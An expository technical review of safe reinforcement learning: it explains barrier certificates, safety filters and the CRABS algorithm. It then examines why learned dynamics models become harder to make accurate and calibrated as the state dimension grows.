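# Learned dynamics models and safety certificates in high-dimensional safe reinforcement learning

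## Safe reinforcement learning, learned models and safety certificates

In safe reinforcement learning, a program must learn to control a system by trial and error while keeping the system out of danger. Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on making mistakes, but with a robot, a car or a power grid, some mistakes are too damaging to make even once. One family of methods therefore learns a model that predicts how the system will move, then uses the predictions to prove in advance that the system will stay within safe limits. The proof applies to the real system only to the extent that the model matches it, and an accurate model is harder to learn when there are more quantities to predict.

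### A cart, a pole and some terms

A standard test problem is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. A controller pushes the cart left or right, and each push is an *action*. The *state* is everything needed to describe the system at one moment, which here means the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ from the vertical, and the rates at which x and θ change. The *state dimension* is therefore four. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the *reward* is a number the controller receives after each step. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

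The *dynamics* are the function T that maps the current state and action to the next state, s′ = T(s, a). The learner is not given T but has a record of transitions (s, a, s′). A *dynamics model* is a function fitted to this record.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) uses two cart-pole tasks that deliberately place high reward next to the safety boundary. In Move, the state is unsafe if the pole leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or the cart goes more than 0.9 from the centre of a track that ends at 1. The reward is x², where x is the cart's position, so the best policy moves the cart as far out as the limit allows. In Swing, the reward is θ², where θ is the pole's angle from vertical, and the pole may lean up to 1.5 radians, which is almost horizontal.

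### Safe when, and how strictly

Safe reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they address failures during training, failures after it, or both. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) counts violations during training separately from those expected of the final policy. *SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses only the final policy, assuming that training happens in a simulator or another setting where failures do no harm. Luo and Ma also aimed for zero violations during training, starting from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. Most earlier methods cannot achieve this even in principle, because they learn what is dangerous by comparing safe trajectories with unsafe ones. Even on a pendulum with only two state dimensions, the methods Luo and Ma compared with their own needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories. A dynamics model can help avoid such violations because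 it can predict failures that have not occurred.

Safety constraints also differ in strictness. Much of the field limits expected cost. The designer assigns a cost c(s, a) to unsafe events and requires the expected total to be at most a budget d. If a toppled pole has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and d is 0.05, a policy that drops the pole in one run out of twenty just meets the requirement. A hard constraint rules out that policy because it requires every state on every trajectory to be safe. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes an intermediate level, at which each constraint must hold with at least a chosen probability.

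Papers disagree on whether to require hard or soft constraints. *SB-TRPO* argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that a positive budget (commonly 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark) confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that hard constraints need accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour, and considers soft constraints adequate when the system can recover from a violation or is trained in simulation. The methods discussed here aim for constraints that are hard or hold with high probability, so both drawbacks apply to them in full.

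### States that are safe and already lost

In Move, the cart's pole may be leaning 10 degrees and rotating outwards fast. This state is within the limits, but if no push that the motor can deliver will stop the pole before 11 degrees, failure is unavoidable. Luo and Ma call such a state irrecoverable. A state is *viable* if some policy can avoid failure from then on. Following older work in control theory, *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the set of all viable states the viability kernel. A controller that only refuses actions whose next state is unsafe can fail, because there may be no permitted action left by the time the rule first applies.

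Viability depends on the whole state, including speeds. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) computed the viable states of a simulated race car with five state dimensions. At low speed, the viable positions extend nearly to the edge of the track, but they shrink inwards as speed rises because a faster car needs more room to brake or turn. The designer can specify the unsafe states by hand (off the track, pole too low), but the irrecoverable states follow from the dynamics and must be computed or learned.

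Massiani and colleagues proved that, for deterministic systems under mild assumptions, any large enough finite penalty for failure makes every optimal policy avoid failure from every viable state. This guarantee does not cover a learner that has yet to find an optimal policy, and the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

A set of states is *forward invariant* under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. If the set also contains no unsafe states, every state in it is viable. In discrete time, it is enough to check that one step from each state in the set leads to another state in the set, because the same check then covers every later step. For stochastic systems, or when safety cannot be checked over an infinite horizon, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weaker form of viability, in which some policy avoids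 failure over a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Four ways to certify

A *safety certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state of a system. Showing that this number meets certain conditions from one step to the next proves that the system stays in a safe set. Three of the four constructions below are functions of this kind, while the last one searches for a proof as the system runs.

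In the discrete-time form that Luo and Ma use, a **barrier certificate** for a policy π is a function h that is non-negative at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. In addition, wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the next state must satisfy h(T(s, π(s))) ≥ 0, where T is the dynamics. By induction, h stays non-negative along the trajectory, so the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state. The proof depends on T only under the fixed policy π and only at states where h is non-negative, so errors in T elsewhere do not affect it. A control barrier function is similar but does not fix the policy, and requires only that some action keep h high enough at the next step.

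A **Lyapunov function** V resembles an energy. It is zero at a target state (say, pole upright and cart at rest in the middle), positive everywhere else, and never increases along a trajectory. For any c, the states with V(s) ≤ c then form a forward-invariant set around the target, provided the set lies inside the region where those conditions hold. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, point out that every Lyapunov function therefore yields a family of barrier functions. A Lyapunov function that falls at every step also proves that the system settles down, so the best policy in Swing, which never settles, cannot have one. As with a barrier certificate, the proof takes the dynamics under the chosen policy as given, and Dawson and colleagues also assume that those dynamics have no jumps. When the model is inexact, control theorists often treat its error as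 a disturbance of known maximum size. The state then converges to a neighbourhood of the target that grows with the error.

The **reachability value function** comes from asking how close to failure the system must come if the controller does its best. Let l(s) measure the distance to the unsafe set, negative inside it; for Move, the smaller of 0.9 − |x| and 0.2 − |θ| will do. The value function then satisfies

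V(s) = min { l(s), maxₐ V(T(s, a)) },

which reads: the worst margin from here on is either the margin now or the worst margin after the best available action. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 are exactly the viable ones, so nothing is wasted. In return the equation takes as given T for every action in every state, where a barrier certificate needs it for one policy on one set.

A safety filter replaces a proposed action when it cannot show that the action is safe. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced a **predictive safety filter**, which plans at each step instead of computing a certificate for the whole state space. It searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps the system within its limits, and leads to a small terminal set from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.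 For the cart, that set might contain the states near the centre with the pole almost upright and almost still. If the search succeeds, the filter applies the first action of the plan. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan it found. The method requires the terminal set, its controller, and a model with unknown parameters, whose probability distribution the designer estimates from data. With a chosen probability, the true state then lies in a tube around the planned path, and the filter tightens the limits by the width of the tube. Because the tube widens along the plan, a poor model leaves few actions available.

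### Learned models and what they do not know

In all four cases the condition depends directly on T, but in practice the designer has only a learned model of it. The proof then needs a *confidence region*, a set of next states that should contain the true one. The region's *coverage* is how often it does, and a model is *calibrated* if its actual coverage equals its stated coverage. Luo and Ma use "calibrated" more strictly, requiring the region to contain the true next state for every state and action.

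Such a region accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to both. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness in the system itself, such as a gust of wind against the pole, and more data will not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of data, so collecting more reduces it. Luo and Ma assume deterministic dynamics, so in their setting all uncertainty about the next state is epistemic.

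A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a kernel κ, which expresses how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other; here an input z is a state together with an action. Given recorded outputs Γ, the prediction at a new input z is a Gaussian with

mean = K_zᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ Γ and variance = κ(z, z) − K_zᵀ (K + Σ)⁻¹ K_z,

where K holds the kernel values among the recorded inputs, K_z those between the recorded inputs and z, and Σ the noise. With common kernels the variance is small near the data and grows away from them, and it can supply the confidence bounds that a safety proof needs. It is reliable only if the kernel suits the function. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, fitted Gaussian processes to a wavy road profile with a stretch of measurements missing. The well-tuned process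 widened its error band over the gap, while wrong kernel settings gave predictions that were both biased and overconfident. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of data points.

*Probabilistic ensembles* are the usual choice for larger problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics* (2018), Chua, Calandra and colleagues trained five neural networks, each on its own random resample of the data, to predict a mean and a variance for the next state. The predicted variances represent aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement among the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. They preferred networks to Gaussian processes, which scale badly with dimension and often use kernels that fit poorly with abrupt changes such as a foot striking the ground. Disagreement is only a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, because all five networks can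 agree and be wrong. A single network's predicted variance is also arbitrary on inputs far from its training data. Luo and Ma also used an ensemble, and described it as a heuristic substitute for a calibrated model.

### Error at home and error abroad

The *training distribution* is the distribution of states and actions in the model's training data. A model can be wrong on this distribution because the data are finite or the function is hard to fit. It can also be wrong because the policy has changed and now visits states that the data hardly cover, which is called *distribution shift*. For example, if the cart stayed near the middle of the track during training, a new policy that heads for the edge requires the model to make predictions for unfamiliar states, and usually unfamiliar actions. Policy optimisation makes this worse. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht,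 Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes how learners drift towards behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong about it, a failure known as *model exploitation*.

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, separated the two errors in a bound on how far a policy's true return η can fall below the return η̂ that the model predicts:

η ≥ η̂ − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ) ].

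Here r_max is the largest possible reward, ε_m is the model's error on the training distribution, and ε_π is the change in the policy since the data were collected. Setting ε_π to zero removes the policy shift and leaves only the term in ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_m = 0.001, that term is about 20 r_max, a fifth of the highest possible return. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is pessimistic. They measured model error and found that it rose as the policy moved away from the one that had gathered the data. With more training data, the error started lower and rose more slowly.

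Staying near the data is an obvious remedy for distribution shift, which gets most of the attention, but it doesn't address the error Luo and Ma observed. They had limited their tasks to between two and four state dimensions, so as not to confuse a failure to learn the dynamics with a failure to guarantee safety given a learned model. In the paper's conclusion, they report that in higher-dimensional state spaces it became harder to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated enough "even under the training data distribution". They suspected that going further would take either better models or an algorithm that tolerates worse ones. The remark is a single sentence without figures. The questions to examine are whether it holds in general, what causes the difficulty, and which of the two solutions is more promising.

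## What a certificate assumes about the learned model

Luo and Ma made their remark about higher dimensions after working on CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), an algorithm that learns a dynamics model, a barrier certificate and a policy together. Its safety argument is short enough to check line by line, so it is easy to find where safety depends on the model being correct.

### A barrier function with two requirements built in

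Write T̂(s, a) for the model's confidence region after action a in state s. For the current policy π, CRABS looks for a barrier certificate h, with the whole confidence region standing in for the unknown true next state. The three requirements are then:

1. h(s₀) ≥ 0 at the starting state s₀.
2. h(s) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever h(s) ≥ 0, h(s′) ≥ 0 for every s′ in T̂(s, π(s)).

Training a neural network to satisfy all three requirements at once is difficult. Luo and Ma instead chose a form for h that satisfies the first two whatever the network's weights are:

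h(s) = 1 − Softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s).

Here f is an ordinary neural network and Softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. The designer writes B by hand so that it is about 0 at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the starting state, the two f terms cancel and Softplus(0) is about 0.69, so h(s₀) is about 0.31. At an unsafe state, B alone exceeds 1, so h is negative. To write B, the designer needs to know the limits on position and angle, but not which states are irrecoverable.

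For the cart and pole, B is 100 times the fraction by which the position or the angle exceeds its limit, whichever fraction is larger. B therefore reaches 1 only when the position or angle is 1% past its limit, so the second requirement can fail in a thin strip just outside the safe set. Moving the limits inwards by 1% would fix this.

### Searching for the worst state

Only the third requirement is left for training. It applies to every state in the *certified set* C, the states where h(s) ≥ 0. Luo and Ma measure the worst outcome of an action by

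U(s, a, h) = the largest value of −h(s′) over all s′ in T̂(s, a),

so the requirement becomes U(s, π(s), h) ≤ 0 everywhere in C. Training alternates between finding the states in C where U is largest and adjusting f to lower U there. This is a form of adversarial training, in which one optimisation looks for counterexamples and another removes them.

The search is the hard part because U can have many separate peaks. CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a sampling method that combines uphill steps with random noise. The noise keeps the candidates spread over different peaks, whereas plain gradient ascent tends to send many of them to the same one. Since h changes little from one training step to the next, CRABS reuses the candidates. Even so, learning barrier functions took 33 of the roughly 60 hours in a typical run of the Swing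 task. A sampling search can also miss a peak, and ruling that out by exhaustive checking takes far more computation as the state gains dimensions.

A function that certifies only a tiny set of states is of little use because the learner can never leave that set. CRABS therefore penalizes h wherever it falls below its value in the previous round, which encourages the certified set to grow.

### Exploring with a safeguard

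If the learner only ever ran its certified policy, it would see the same states again and again. CRABS therefore explores with a noisy version of that policy. At each step it draws 100 candidate actions and takes one for which U(s, a, h) ≤ 0. If none qualifies, it falls back on the certified policy's own action, which meets the condition by the third requirement. (The paper's pseudocode has U ≤ 1 at this point. The requirement itself and the appendix both use 0, and the proof fails with 1, because h could then be as low as −1 at the next state.)

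One round of the whole algorithm runs as follows:

1. Collect new trajectories with the safeguard in place: six per round in Swing, one in the other tasks.
2. Retrain the ensemble of five dynamics networks on all the data so far.
3. Train h to certify the current policy under the new model.
4. Improve the policy's reward while adversarial training keeps the policy certifiable under h.

More data makes the five networks agree more closely, which shrinks the confidence region. There are then fewer possible next states to check, so the third requirement holds at more states. This enlarges the certified set and lets the learner collect data from new places. Luo and Ma plotted this for the Move task. At the start, the ensemble agreed only around the path of the initial policy. Over 15 rounds, both the area of agreement and the certified set expanded.

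### The proof, premise by premise

The safety proof has four premises:

- **The start is certified.** The form of h guarantees this.
- **No unsafe state is certified.** The form of h guarantees this too, apart from the 1% strip.
- **From every certified state, the whole confidence region is certified.** This rests on the search having found every violation.
- **At every certified state, the true next state lies in the confidence region.** This is the assumption that the model is calibrated in Luo and Ma's strict sense. No step of CRABS checks it.

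The rest is the usual induction for a barrier certificate. If the system is in C at one step, its next state lies in the confidence region (fourth premise), which lies inside C (third premise). The system therefore stays in C and never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose that at step 400 the true next state falls outside the confidence region. The third premise covers only states inside the region, so h may be negative at step 401. If it is, the premise no longer applies, because it covers only steps that begin in C. The pole may already be irrecoverable even though it is still well within its limits, and the safeguard's fallback action is no longer justified. A single miss can therefore void the guarantee for the rest of the episode.

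A miss does no harm if the true next state still lands in C, because the induction resumes from there. But if the first three premises hold, every violation must begin with a miss.

Exploration makes the fourth premise more demanding. The true next state must lie in the region for every action the safeguard lets through, not only for the certified policy's action. The safeguard also selects for model errors. Suppose all 100 candidate actions are dangerous, and the model predicts this correctly for 99 of them. The safeguard will reject those 99 and take the one the model gets wrong.

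### Five points in place of a region

Luo and Ma call it an open question how to obtain a model that is provably well calibrated, especially when the data distribution shifts. CRABS instead uses a confidence region consisting of the five mean predictions of its ensemble. The networks also predict variances, but CRABS does not use them to construct the region.

In a continuous state space, the true next state will almost never coincide exactly with one of the five points, so the fourth premise, read literally, is false at nearly every step. In practice, the method relies on the true state being close to one of them. Because h is continuous, it will usually have a similar value at both, and if that value is comfortably above zero, the true state is certified too. But the third requirement is only that h be at least zero, so training does nothing to ensure this margin. Five points also enclose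 no volume once the state has more than four dimensions.

In a footnote to the 2022 revision of their paper, Luo and Ma say they do not offer an end-to-end formal guarantee, because neither the adversarial optimisation nor the networks' uncertainty estimates come with worst-case guarantees. The revision also adds the word "empirically" to the sentence in the 2021 conference version that describes the goal as achieving zero violations. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, the guarantees of other methods in this family also depend on assumptions about the dynamics, the validity of the certificate, the model's uncertainty and whether the optimisation problem has a solution.

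### Why a good average is not enough

A dynamics network learns by minimising its average error over the recorded transitions, but the certificate has to hold even at the worst state in C. Suppose a model predicts the pole's angle perfectly on 99.9% of transitions and is wrong by 0.1 radians on the rest. Its average error is only 0.0001 radians, but an error of 0.1 radians is half the lean that Move permits. The errors are also likely to occur near the limits, where they matter most, because a cautious policy rarely goes there and so records little data.

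Frauenknecht and colleagues give a similar bound on how far a policy's real return can fall short of its predicted return. The bound depends on the largest model error anywhere in the region where the learner uses the model, accumulated over the time horizon. A low average error over that region does not reduce the bound if the model is inaccurate in one part of it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators and their risks, adds that a model's one-step likelihood need not correlate with how well a controller performs when it uses the model. It argues that the safety question is often counterfactual, namely whether a different action in the same state would have led to a different outcome. A model can score well on recorded actions and still predict the outcomes of other actions badly, because the data seldom include those alternatives.

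Model exploitation makes model errors more dangerous. In the fourth step of each round, CRABS searches for a policy with high reward among those that the model predicts will stay in C. In Move, the reward grows as the cart nears the edge of the track. If the model overestimates how quickly the cart can stop at some position near the edge, the constraint is too loose there, and optimizing for reward pushes the policy toward that position. The penalty that encourages C to grow has a similar effect, since C is easiest to extend where the model wrongly predicts a safe next state. Errors that make the model too pessimistic only make the learner more cautious. A confidence region that is too wide therefore reduces reward, while one that is too narrow or in the wrong place makes the policy less safe.

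*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitation of this kind is almost impossible to exclude. It calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. For finite sets of states and actions, it shows that every model is exploitable over the set of all stationary policies (those whose choice of action depends only on the current state), unless the model's ranking of policies exactly matches the real one or, in degenerate cases, every policy scores the same. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out exploitation either.

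Many of these reversals may be too small to matter, so the paper also asks when a model can be trusted not to produce large ones. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's worst-case error, measured as the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state. No two policies can then swap places by more than ε on both sides as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

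The left-hand side is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead rewards still count. CRABS uses γ = 0.99, so its effective horizon and highest possible return are both 100. Excluding reversals larger than 1% of that return means setting ε = 1. The right-hand side then becomes 1 + 1/√δ, so δ can be at most about 0.0001 at every state and for every action.

This figure does not transfer directly to the cart and pole. In a continuous deterministic system, a prediction of a single next state that is even slightly off has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth. The theorem also concerns the ranking of policies by return, and a reversed ranking need not involve any danger. The reliance on the worst-case error and the steep penalty for a long horizon do carry over.

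Two recent measurements found little exploitation in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by following gradients through a learned model, compared predicted with actual returns on the task of swinging up a two-link arm. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to its planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

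*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner it tested overestimated its discounted return by about 2. The overestimate grew from 2.05–2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead to 2.41–2.56 at 30 steps. However, some optimism was expected from the way the value estimates were fitted, and adding gradient-based optimisation to a sampling planner did not noticeably increase exploitation of the learned model.

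These results are reassuring about average returns over short horizons, but they are weaker evidence about certificates, because a certificate can fail at one rarely visited state without changing the average return.

### Rare misses over many steps

A barrier certificate uses only one-step predictions, each starting from the system's actual state, so errors do not build up from step to step as they do in long simulated trajectories. But each step adds another chance of a wrong prediction.

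Suppose the true next state falls outside the confidence region with probability 0.1% at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one miss in 1,000 steps, the length of one episode of Move, is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A model with 99.9% coverage, which is very good by most standards, would more likely than not miss at least once in a 1,000-step episode. With 95% coverage, a common choice in statistics, the chance of no miss in even 100 steps is about 0.6%. For a 99% chance of no miss in a 1,000-step episode, the miss rate must be no more than about one in 100,000. For the same chance over 100 such episodes, it must be no more than about one in ten million. Confirming a rate that low by testing would take tens of millions of transitions.

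Assuming that misses are independent is a simplification. Model errors tend to cluster because neighbouring states share the same gaps in the data. If misses came in runs of ten at the same average rate, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps would drop to about 10%, but ten misses in a row are more likely than one to take the system out of the certified set. The miss rate also depends on which states the policy visits, and each round of CRABS changes the policy.

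### Results in two to four dimensions

CRABS did notably well despite these weaknesses. Luo and Ma tested it on four simulated tasks. In Upright and Tilt, a pendulum must not fall below the horizontal. Its state has two dimensions, angle and angular velocity. Upright gives the highest reward when the pendulum is vertical, so seeking reward also keeps it away from the unsafe region. Tilt rewards holding it at about 0.41 radians, the largest angle at which the motor can keep it balanced, so a small overshoot can lead to a fall the motor can't stop. The other two tasks, Move and Swing, are cart-pole problems with four state dimensions. Any safety violation ended the episode with a penalty of 30.

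The experiments compared CRABS with four other algorithms. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard method with no safety mechanism beyond the penalty, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits expected cost while making small changes to the policy. SAC and CPO both started from a safe policy. Recovery RL and SQRL learn to estimate risk from earlier data. Each received 40,000 recorded steps that included failures, and those failures did not count towards its total.

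CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs on each task, while all the other methods had many. Luo and Ma present most of the counts as curves, but they describe a reduction from several hundred to zero on these tasks. With its penalty raised to 100, SAC still had around 167 violations, and its reward could be very low. In Swing, SAC had the fewest violations of the four baselines and Recovery RL the most. Safety did come with lower reward. CRABS learned faster at first, but SAC earned the highest reward in both Move and Swing.

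Luo and Ma also tried replacing the learned certificate with a hand-drawn set of safe states. According to the conference version of the paper, this set met the first two requirements but not necessarily the third. This variant had many violations and low rewards, so the third requirement mattered even in systems this small.

If every run had the same chance of a violation, sixteen runs without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of up to 17% per run. The zero count also covers only the period after CRABS took over. Luo and Ma obtained the initial policy by running ordinary SAC for 100,000 steps and keeping the first safe version they found. For Move and Swing, they then trained the first dynamics model on 500 safe trajectories of 1,000 steps each, generated by noisy versions of that policy. This gave them about half a million transitions for a system with four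 state dimensions. With that much data on such a small system, the five predictions were probably accurate enough that the missing margin did not matter, but this is a guess because the paper does not report coverage.

### What Luo and Ma reported about higher dimensions

The remark about accuracy and calibration on the training distribution appears in the conclusion of Luo and Ma's 2022 revision. They present it as an observation from their experiments and leave high-dimensional state spaces as an open question. The conference version's conclusion only briefly mentions "less accurate learned dynamics model in higher dimension environments" as a direction for future work.

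In both versions, Luo and Ma also write, when describing the tasks, that the main obstacle to scaling up is the need for "significantly more data" to learn a model that can predict long trajectories. This is a different problem from inaccuracy and poor calibration on the training distribution. A shortage of data can be fixed by collecting more, at least in simulation, and the barrier condition does not use long trajectories. Inaccuracy and poor calibration directly undermine the fourth premise, and collecting data from new places would not necessarily fix them.

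Luo and Ma do not specify, for either statement, which higher-dimensional systems they tried, the number of dimensions, the size of the errors or the coverage of the ensemble. They also do not report whether the model failed by being too uncertain, which would have left CRABS unable to certify much, or too confident, which would have led to violations.

In a class project, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Flannery tried CRABS on tasks with more dimensions. They report that the main criticism in the CRABS paper's public peer review was that its tasks had too few. They used a cart with two linked poles and a one-legged hopping robot, both with 11-dimensional observations. (An observation can have more dimensions than the state. The cart with two poles has only six state dimensions, which are one position, two angles and their rates of change.) In their first few attempts, the learner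 lost its safe initial policy within a few rounds and behaved unsafely. They completed only a few full runs and drew no conclusion about whether CRABS works in higher dimensions.

Chen and Flannery suspected that the dynamics model was not causing the problem, because the five networks in the hopper's ensemble came to make nearly the same predictions in the range of joint angles that the robot kept visiting. Their test varied only two of the 11 observed quantities, with the other nine held fixed and the action set to zero. It also compared the networks' predictions with one another but not with the simulator, so the model could still have been wrong in the way Luo and Ma described.

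## Prediction error as the state dimension grows

Luo and Ma's remark about higher dimensions could mean that extra state variables themselves make a model less accurate, or that systems with many state variables, such as walking robots, are harder to predict for other reasons. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes accurate modelling as especially hard in "complex environments with high-dimensional state and action spaces", but does not separate the two causes. The remedy depends on which cause is at work, because compressing the state helps only if the number of variables is part of the problem.

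The state dimension is only the number of state variables. The *intrinsic dimension* of the data is the number of independent directions in which the recorded states vary, and it can be much smaller than the state dimension. The complexity of the dynamics is how sharply and irregularly the next state depends on the current one.

Prediction error can fall as the state dimension grows. Reacher, a simulated robot arm with five joints, has ten state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, replaced each angle with its sine and cosine, which raised the state dimension to 15 and substantially improved predictions. An angle jumps from 2π to 0 when a joint completes a turn, but its sine and cosine change smoothly, so the dynamics became simpler while the intrinsic dimension stayed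 the same.

Conversely, a function of one variable can be too complex for a network. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, trained networks on 5,000 examples of y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). A network with three hidden layers of 64 units fitted the curve, but networks with a single hidden layer of 64 or 2,048 units did not. Abbas and colleagues use the term "model inadequacy" for error on the training distribution that remains however much data the learner collects.

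### The classical worst case

Statisticians describe the difficulty of learning a class of functions by its *minimax rate*, which is how fast the error of the best possible method shrinks on the hardest function in the class. Let β be the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of derivatives that stay within fixed limits. For β = 1, the function simply has a maximum steepness. With n noisy samples and d inputs, the root-mean-square error shrinks in proportion to

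n^(−β/(2β+d)).

A rough argument for β = 1 shows where the exponent comes from. To know the function to within ε everywhere, a learner needs data in every cell of a grid with spacing of about ε, which has about (1/ε)^d cells. Averaging out the noise in one cell takes about 1/ε² samples. The total is about (1/ε)^(d+2) samples, so halving the error takes about 2^(d+2) times as much data.

For a dynamics model, d is the total number of state and action variables. Cart-pole has five inputs, so halving the error takes 128 times the data. The Walker, a two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has 17 observed quantities and six motor torques. With 23 inputs, halving the error takes 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times the data. Luo and Ma began with half a million transitions in Move and Swing. If a 23-input model started with that many, halving its error once would take about 17 trillion transitions.

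Smoother functions take less data to learn. With β = 2, the factors fall to about 23 for cart-pole and 12,000 for the Walker. Deterministic dynamics, which Luo and Ma assume, also reduce the data needed because there is no noise to average out. For β = 1, the factor is then 2^d, which is 32 for cart-pole and still about 8 million for the Walker.

The classical rate assumes independent samples, but the states along a trajectory depend on one another. Ziemann, Sandberg and Matni (2022), in *Single Trajectory Nonparametric Learning of Nonlinear Dynamics*, showed that least squares can achieve the same kind of rate from one trajectory of a suitably stable system. Their error bound is proportional to T^(−1/(2+q)), where T is the trajectory length and q measures how quickly the class of candidate functions grows at finer resolution. Setting q = d/β recovers the classical exponent. Their main theorem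 requires q < 2, so for β = 1 it covers only one-dimensional inputs, but they give a similar result for larger q.

Stability matters because it makes the influence of earlier states fade, so that later states add new information. If the distance between any two trajectories shrinks by a factor L at each step, the part of the bound that accounts for dependence contains 1/((1 − L)²T), where T is the trajectory length. Raising L from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore requires a trajectory 100 times longer to keep this term the same.

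The minimax rate is a worst case over all functions of a given smoothness, including many that would not describe the dynamics of any real machine. Real systems can be much easier to learn if the data occupy only a small part of the state space or if the dynamics have a simple structure.

### Data that fill only part of the space

A walking robot visits few of the possible combinations of joint angles and speeds. The Minkowski dimension is one measure of how much space its data occupy. If it takes about (1/r)^d boxes of side r to cover the data, the dimension is d, however many variables are recorded.

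*Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) proved that neural networks can achieve the classical rate with this d in place of the number of inputs, and that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. *Estimation of a regression function on a manifold* (Kohler, Langer and Reif, 2021) proved a similar result for data on a smooth surface. *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (Jiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to data that lie only near such a surface. Its error bounds still grow with the number of inputs, but polynomially instead of exponentially.

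To test the theory, Nakada and Imaizumi kept the number of inputs at 128 and placed the data on spheres of 4, 16, 64 or 100 dimensions. They trained networks on 100 to 1,000 samples. Error was lower for spheres of lower dimension, and it fell faster with extra data at 4 and 16 dimensions than at 64 and 100. The theorem applies to the network that fits the data best, which ordinary training may not find.

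Reinforcement learning data may have a much lower intrinsic dimension than the state space. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that, in deterministic systems controlled by an idealised, very wide policy network, the states reached within a short time concentrate near a surface of at most 2a + 1 dimensions, where a is the number of action variables. In four MuJoCo tasks, the measured intrinsic dimension was below this limit and far below the state dimension. In a simulated linear system with one action, it stayed at or below 3 as the state dimension was raised from 3 to 10.

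For the Walker's six torques, the limit is 13. A fixed policy makes the action a function of the state, so the action adds no further dimensions. At β = 1, halving the error would take about 33,000 times as much data, instead of 34 million times as much. Exploring with random changes to all six torques could raise d to 19 and the factor to about 2 million.

Low intrinsic dimension makes prediction easier on the training distribution, but it also leaves most of the surrounding state space without data. This is a problem for a barrier certificate, which must hold throughout the certified set. In CRABS, that set has the full dimension of the state space because the barrier function h is continuous and positive at the starting state.

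### Dynamics with a simple structure

For some classes of functions, the amount of data needed does not grow exponentially with the dimension, even when the data fill the whole space. Nakada and Imaizumi's comparison includes the Barron class, for which the root-mean-square error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, so halving the error always takes four times the data. However, a function needs more derivatives to belong to this class as the number of inputs grows.

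Ziemann and colleagues' analysis gives almost the same rate for linear dynamics, but the number of coefficients still grows with the dimensions. A linear model has 20 coefficients with cart-pole's dimensions and 391 with the Walker's, so by their bound the Walker would need roughly 20 times as much data for the same total error.

Many larger systems also consist of parts that interact with only a few others. In Lorenz-96, a standard chaotic test system based on the atmosphere, each variable's rate of change depends on only four variables, however many there are in total. *Adaptive Nonlinear Vector Autoregression* (2025) reports that a forecasting method with fixed quadratic terms needs roughly 4,000 steps of training data for Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, and at least 500,000 for a 100-variable Lorenz-96. That is at least about 125 times the data for 33 times the variables,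 which is a steep increase but far from exponential. A model that included only the terms for interacting variables would need far fewer coefficients.

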